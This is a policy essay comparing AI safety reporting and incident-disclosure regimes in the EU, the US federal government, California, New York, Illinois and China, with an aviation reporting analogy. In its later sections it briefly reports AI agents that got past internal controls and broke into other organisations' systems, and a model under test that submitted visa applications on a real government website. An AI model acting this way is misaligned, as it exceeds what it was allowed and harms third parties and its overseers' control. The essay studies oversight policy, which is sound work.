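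The code then lists measures for protecting the weights of unreleased models. A company keeps a register of every device and location where it stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. It authorises only the people and software that need access and reviews their access at least every six months. It also checks the background of staff who could read or change the weights. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its model report. It doesn't have to protect a model this way if anyone can already download a more capable one.

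The AI Office should therefore learn, without asking, what each signatory is defending against and how. But although the code tells companies to limit how many people have the most direct access to the weights, it doesn't set a maximum or require them to report the number. A company could describe its access controls at length and never mention whether 30 people or 900 have that access. An official who wanted to compare companies would have to ask each one for the number.

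### Who answers for risk inside the company

The code also calls for signatories to decide who in the company is responsible for severe risks, and it describes one arrangement that would be enough. In that arrangement, a committee of the board oversees the whole process. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and cannot also run research or products. A head of audit or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. Companies may organise themselves differently if they cover the same responsibilities.

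These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the job. Signatories also promise a healthy attitude to risk. The code suggests some signs of this, such as anonymous surveys finding that employees are comfortable raising concerns, or the company acting on concerns that staff report internally.

Much less of this has to reach the AI Office. The framework describes who is responsible for what. The model report explains how the company decided to go ahead with the model, and what access and resources its testers had. Neither has to contain the safety team's budget, the survey results or the number of times the risk officer objected to a release. Signatories must keep track of key decisions about risk, but they need not compile those records until the AI Office asks for them.

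### What the Commission can demand

The model reports depend on companies' willingness to sign the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the Act itself requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The article doesn't mention frameworks or model reports. A company that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects such a company to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the code, and warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

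A signatory sends the AI Office its framework, its model reports and their updates, and serious incident reports without being asked. It provides the technical file, detailed descriptions of its architecture and tests, and its records of key decisions only on request.

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request any of these documents, and any further information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. The Commission must state in the request what it wants, why, and by when, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. An expert panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

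*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate the model if the company's answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model and its source code. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. These powers suit questions about design fairly well, since an expert with the source code can check some of what the company wrote. They are poorly suited to organisational questions, because neither article provides for officials to enter a company's offices or to interview employees outside a structured dialogue. Officials therefore rely mainly on the company's own account of how it made a decision.

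The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they include restricting a model's availability and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models released before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

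The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

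*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an article by Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reports that the Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions to Euractiv but did not name the companies that received them. She said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

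A good model report would already have answered the question about theft. Some recipients may not have signed the code or may have had no recent model to report on, or their reports may not have told officials enough. The Commission has not said which explanation applies. It had to ask follow-up questions about security within a month of gaining the power to do so, even though the code's reporting requirements are more specific about security than about any other subject.

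More questions followed in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

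Some supporters of the law think the questions are not enough. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders, signed by several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

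### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came close to a national reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to give the federal government information about training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of adversarial tests. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify the exact content or format of the reports.

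In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to fill in those details. It would have covered American companies that planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a computing cluster with very fast connections between its machines and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a model in 1,000,000 seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. Real training is slower, but the government would have heard about companies that had the means to build such a model as well as those with definite plans. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

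Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter. It would then have sent them questions, which they had 30 days to answer, about:

- their current and planned training and development work, and how they protected training from interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital measures that protected them;
- the results of adversarial tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives;
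- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability or on national security.

The American rule would have given officials earlier notice than the EU's code does, because a company would have reported a training run before starting it. But it would have required much less information about how the company was organised. The last item might have allowed the bureau to ask who could stop a release, but the proposal did not require it to.

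The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. The bureau argued that the government needed to know whether companies could supply dependable models for defence, and whether foreign adversaries could steal or sabotage them. Critics replied that Congress had not passed the law to supervise AI developers permanently. The courts never had to settle the question, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had adopted a final rule, and the proposal lapsed. The 1950 law did not depend on the order, so a later administration could try again. States including California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

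### China's filings

China has collected information from companies for longer, and mainly for a different purpose. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting a service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, what the service uses it for, and the company's own security assessment. The regulator publishes a short description but not the assessment.

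The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, extended this duty to chatbots and similar services for the public. In practice, a company has to pass a review before launching a service. It submits information on where its training data came from, the rules its workers follow when labelling data, lists of blocked keywords, and the questions it used to test the model. A 2024 technical standard set minimums, including 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative services, so it had many more filings to compare than the EU can expect from 5 to 15 developers.

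The Chinese forms also cover organisation in some detail. A company filing an algorithm has to describe its internal rules for monitoring, assessment and emergencies, and the unit and people responsible for its security, so officials can find out whom to contact.

But these filings mostly measure the safety of content, above all political content. A company can show that its chatbot refuses forbidden questions without revealing how well it protects its weights or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. China has shown that a government can obtain detailed filings from hundreds of companies before launch, and can require precise tests when it knows what it wants, but it has not yet shown that a government can do the same for the risks that most worry Western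 regulators.

### Why organisation comes last

The schemes differ most in how they treat design and agree most in how little they ask about organisation.

| Scheme | Security | Organisation | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues (proposal, 2024) | Standards, access controls and break-ins, for governments, competitors and experts | Reviews, audits and screening, including procedures that failed or that the company did not adopt | Architecture, data, objectives and techniques, for governments only |
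| EU AI Act and code of practice | Expected attackers and all protective measures, filed unasked by signatories | Responsibilities and the decision to proceed, filed unasked by signatories; other key decisions on request | Outline and test results filed unasked by signatories; detailed choices and reasons on request |
| US Commerce proposal (2024, never in force) | Protection of training and weights, quarterly | No specific question | Current and planned training, with results of adversarial tests, quarterly |
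| Chinese filings | Mostly control of content and data | Responsible unit, staff and internal rules | Type and purpose of the algorithm, data sources, labelling rules and test questions |

Part of the reason is that the three government schemes tie reporting to a model, a computing cluster or a service rather than to the company as a whole. Releasing a model triggers a European report, planning a training run or acquiring a new cluster would have triggered an American one, and offering a public service triggers a Chinese filing. A regulator that starts from a model will naturally ask what it can do and how its developer tested it. The safety team's budget and how often the board overrules the team are not specific to any one model, so they are easily left out.

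Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that rules should apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, instead of the amount of computing used to train one of its models. One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. A compute threshold for models can also cover a university or small firm that happens to cross it, and miss a leading developer's smaller but more capable system.

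They also point to risks that do not come from a finished model. A company can fail to protect its weights or research secrets, or give AI agents too much freedom inside its own systems, whether or not it is about to release anything. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies for similar reasons. A bank's safety depends on how it manages its loans and reserves together, so a supervisor who examined each loan separately could miss that the bank was close to failure.

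A spending threshold would have gaps too. A large company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, though a law could deal with this by counting them together. A small company might also build a dangerous model cheaply by copying a larger company's methods. That gap is harder to close, and probably requires keeping some threshold for models alongside the one for companies. For organisational reporting, though, Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument seems right. How a company makes decisions affects all its models, including those it never releases, so asking about it only when a model goes on sale makes little sense.

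A regulator that started from the company would still have to decide what to ask. Organisational facts are hard to measure, even though they are easy to describe. METR (2025) published a sample framework that any company can use to meet the EU code, with a section on defining responsibilities. The template is useful to a company that intends to follow it, but it also makes it easy to write a respectable chapter on responsibility that has little to do with how the company works. Comparing companies' policies has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures on release decisions and responsibility with the policies of eight developers. The published frameworks it lists, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, describe what the companies intend to do, which may differ from what they do.

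A regulator can learn only a little from numbers. Suppose a company reports that its safety committee blocked no releases last year. The committee may be too weak to block anything, or the engineers may have fixed every serious problem before it met. A regulator could learn more by asking about the last five times safety staff recommended a delay, including what the company then did and who decided. It should also ask for the emails and minutes written at the time, because the people who wrote them were trying to settle an argument with colleagues and were less likely to be thinking about how a regulator would read them.

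## The case for published safety plans and limited incident reports

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and to tell the state about serious incidents and about risks from models they use internally. No American state asks for the emails or minutes of a developer's safety committee. Defenders of this lighter approach think governments can't justify asking for much more while evidence on AI risks is limited.

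### Acting on thin evidence

Much of the reasoning comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it, and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the work. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of governing a technology before scientists know much about its risks. It bases its recommendations on "trust but verify".

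*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, develops the argument. A government that responds too early may entrench policies that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents California's law as a way to ease this dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence for later policy. Since companies have much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check their claims.

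Supporters of published safety plans and people who want reporting before precise rules agree that governments should gather evidence first, but they differ over who decides what goes into a report. Answers are easier to compare when a regulator writes the form. Companies that write their own frameworks under broad headings can describe hazards that no official would have thought to ask about, but they can also leave out embarrassing numbers.

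In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that governments should start with mandated transparency because AI moves too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. He also says that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A rule that names one test may be useless within a year, but a duty to explain how a company tests for dangerous abilities still makes sense when the tests change.

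Thin evidence is a good reason not to write precise rules, but it doesn't settle how much companies should have to report. A government that lacks evidence could just as reasonably ask for more information. The usual reply is that each extra question takes companies time and puts another secret in a government file, perhaps for officials who can't use it. Singer and colleagues call California's law a critical first step, and say the state must still make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen the system for evaluating models.

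Several contributors to their report have since changed jobs. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, works at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives companies' reports. The argument may still be right, but it appeals to people close to the companies as well as to people in government.

### What SB 53 makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became law in September 2025. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law defines anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, as a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer,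 meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

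A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. On security, the framework describes how the company protects unreleased model weights from tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders. On organisation, it describes the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the framework, and how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this and, like the EU's code, doesn't require a company to disclose how many people can copy its weights.

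The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose very little about design. They have to list a model's languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its architecture, training methods or the safeguards they rejected. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post some documentation about their training data.

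### What the state learns in private

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover a stage when, as Kwon and Casper pointed out, outsiders see almost nothing of a model. But the developers write the summaries, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessments.

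Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Officials could learn from the form that something went wrong, but perhaps not which safeguard failed. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Stolen weights, for example, count only if the theft leads to death or injury.

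The California Legislature tried to address companies' fear that a rival or a thief would profit from disclosure. Incident reports and summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. However, these rules leave readers with little way to tell whether a redaction was necessary.

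Employees can sometimes fill that gap, because they know whether managers follow the framework. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

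This protection covers fewer people than it may seem to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that nobody logs copies of the weights may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but it may not help if the failure to log copies is dangerous yet legal. Much dangerous conduct may be legal because the AI law sets so few minimum standards.

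### Fines and yearly reviews

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

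The penalty for breaking a framework is probably the most important part of the law. Many developers had already published frameworks voluntarily and could abandon them whenever they became inconvenient. In California, a large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law.

To keep the law current, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of an incident or the contents of a framework, and the department can recommend changes to the legislature but can't make them itself.

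### What California gave up

California legislators had first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, be able to shut them down promptly and undergo annual outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy was part of the reason later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

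Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits and let the attorney general adjust the law's definitions, but legislators dropped both provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Without audits, the law provides much less of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The loss of the attorney general's power also fits poorly with the case for this kind of law, which is that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. The 10^26 threshold is itself a fixed rule, and changing it now takes a new statute. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, as Moses notes, unless they get a two-thirds vote or take some other special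 route.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that took much of its wording from California, and she signed the final version in March 2026.

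Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual independent audit as the Illinois law's main step beyond the other two. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
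|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities | Same thresholds |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
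| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Statement renewed at least every two years | Statement renewed at least every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

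The registration statements contain company names, addresses, major owners and people to contact. They tell officials whom they are regulating, but nothing about safety.

New York's biggest addition is an office, funded by the large developers, in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. It could probably ask every large developer how many people can copy its model weights, without new legislation. If the office uses its powers this way, the New York law would be the closest of the three to requiring reports first and writing precise rules later.

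The Illinois audit may produce better information about how developers are organised than anything else in these laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. But the developer may redact the report before sending it to the state. And the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

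These laws are likely to matter outside the three states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard, since developers operate the same models across the country. However, only California's law was in force in December 2026.

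### What the developers want from Washington

The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Even so, *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds signs of an emerging consensus that companies should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. It cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws.

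The leading developers have asked for different amounts of disclosure. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal or state transparency law similar to the one California later adopted. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a document on each model's tests and safeguards, and would make it illegal for them to lie about following the framework. Anthropic endorsed California's bill, SB 53, two months later.

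OpenAI was more concerned about duplication. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the government should oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards.

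All three states partly adopted OpenAI's position. California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York has a similar provision, but developers must send the state copies of those reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. A weak federal reporting standard would not qualify in any of the three states, although Congress could still override their laws.

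### Who decides what is safe enough

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the main criticism of California's approach, that a company that finds a catastrophic risk doesn't have to reduce it. The statute largely supports this reading. A large developer must describe how it applies safeguards and then do what it described, but it chooses what to promise.

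Suppose two companies, X and Y, each find that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. X's framework promises that a committee will "consider appropriate safeguards". Y's promises that the company won't release such a model until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. X's committee meets briefly, and both companies release their models without an outside test. Only Y has broken the law. Y's lawyers will probably advise a vaguer framework next year, and the law lets the company adopt one if it publishes a justification within 30 days, even a weak one.

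Defenders can reply that publication puts pressure on X. Customers, investors, journalists and X's own staff can compare the two frameworks and ask why X promises so little. They can also see if Y weakens its framework. This pressure does work, but only on weaknesses that readers can find. Companies can redact the details of their security, and few outsiders could judge those details even if they were published. The California report itself was sceptical about voluntary transparency. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* quotes its finding of "systemic opacity in key areas".

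A better reply is that nobody yet knows what minimum standard to require. If legislators had set one in 2025, it might already have been too low, and companies might have treated it as all they had to do. That is a good argument against precise minimums, but a much weaker one against a general duty. Schuett and colleagues also thought it too early for most precise rules, and recommended starting with a principle such as keeping risks at an acceptable level. The California Legislature came close to this when it wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it put those words in the law's findings and did not make due care a duty.

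Hochul's objection to the original RAISE Act explains why legislators hesitate. A company can't be sure in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk. But this uncertainty would fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford advice, and the published frameworks would reduce it over time. If four of five developers have outsiders test their safeguards before release, the fifth will struggle to argue that this is impractical. A general duty with published frameworks therefore seems better than frameworks alone, because X would have to defend its decision as well as its paperwork.

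California may go further than SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. Defenders of SB 53 could take this as a sign that a modest law can lead to a stronger one. But the emergency office's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether evidence gathered under SB 53 influenced the order.

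## The case for voluntary sharing, and the objections to mandates

California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most close calls, such as a nearly successful theft of model weights. Legislators could widen the definition, but near misses are hard to define in advance. A developer's filters may block thousands of odd actions by its models in a week, and an engineer's judgment is usually a better guide to which one was alarming than a statutory definition. Supporters of voluntary sharing think the engineer will talk about it if it is safe to do so, and that a legal duty makes it less safe.

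The Frontier Model Forum (2026) makes the industry's case for voluntary sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts that a law may require companies to report serious incidents if the definitions are precise and tied to specific harms. But it wants near misses, false alarms and early warnings to stay in voluntary channels, where companies, researchers and governments can all contribute and learn.

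One objection to mandates is that people stop sharing information if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. If describing a weakness to another company could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, lawyers will tell engineers to say less. A broad duty could also bury officials in minor reports, and a vague one would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare their reports.

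The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures or examples. By May 2026 it had tried the scheme only among its members and was still exploring how to share with governments. The three categories also leave out most of what regulators find hardest to learn, such as whether a company's executives have overruled its safety staff.

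### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation offers much better evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

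The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends NASA a form about something unsafe. Analysts with experience in aviation read it and may phone for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the person's name, stamped with the date, and removes identifying details before adding the account to its database. If the FAA learns of the same violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

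- filed the report within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

Accidents, crimes and conduct that shows a pilot to be unfit to fly get no protection.

NASA has received more than two million reports and has used them to issue thousands of hazard alerts. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Much of the information in the reports concerns mistakes that nobody else noticed, so a questionnaire that produced the same information would be hard to design. However, NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. They are more useful for identifying hazards than for deciding where to set regulatory limits.

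Three features of ASRS would be hard to copy for AI. First, there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who filed it. With only a dozen leading AI developers, a description of the model or the incident might identify the company. Second, ASRS protects individuals, whereas AI proposals mostly protect companies, whose managers decide what to disclose. Third, ASRS supplements a system that is largely compulsory. Airlines must report accidents, the FAA has detailed rules and inspectors, and pilots file partly because their licences are at risk.

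The last of these matters most, because immunity is worth only as much as the penalty it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has an incident and outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering it. If the incident becomes known, the company pays a penalty of 100 and loses 5 from bad publicity. Staying silent has an expected cost of 10.5 and reporting without protection costs 105, so the company stays silent. If the government waives the penalty for companies that report, reporting costs only 5, so the company reports. But if the law sets no penalty, the government has nothing to waive. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.5 and reporting still costs 5, so the company stays silent.

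The amnesty that brought the US Environmental Protection Agency 11,000 undisclosed studies fits this pattern. Companies came forward because they already had a duty to disclose and faced penalties for not having done so. The amnesty is therefore evidence for adding protection for companies that disclose to a mandate, but only weak evidence for replacing the mandate with voluntary sharing.

### What Washington asked for in 2026

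The US federal government spent most of 2026 trying to get companies to cooperate without new laws. In June, President Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In July, the White House announced a group for developers and providers of essential services to share information on security vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal reported in *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

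That month OpenAI said its AI agents had got past internal controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Other incidents followed, and on 29 September Trump and industry leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

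Trump also signed an executive order that day, mostly about terminology. He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader, alongside officials including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already handles reports of cyberattacks, had no visible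 part in it.

The Force's tone changed on 9 October, after Anthropic told it that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a real government website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the Force's full statement. In it, the Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process "is not optional". The statement did not define "incident", cite a law that created the duty, or name a penalty.

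The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

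Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that on 12 November the Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. An unnamed official told her that the existing standards for taking action after cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) instead describes a discussion about how to get providers of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The two accounts may describe parts of the same plan, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to report its own model's behaviour.

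| Measure | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, a dedicated team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| Executive order, 29 September | New wording in official documents | Binds federal agencies, not companies |
| Force's statement, 9 October | Immediate disclosure of incidents and repair of harm | Presented as mandatory, with no law or penalty named |
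| Force's advice, 12 November | Limits on regulatory liability for a year or more | Advice to agencies, which does not bind courts or states |
| Existing federal rule for listed companies | Disclosure of material cybersecurity incidents within four business days | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents | Binding |

The October statement may still influence companies that want federal contracts or good relations with the White House. But reporting arrangements were little firmer by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

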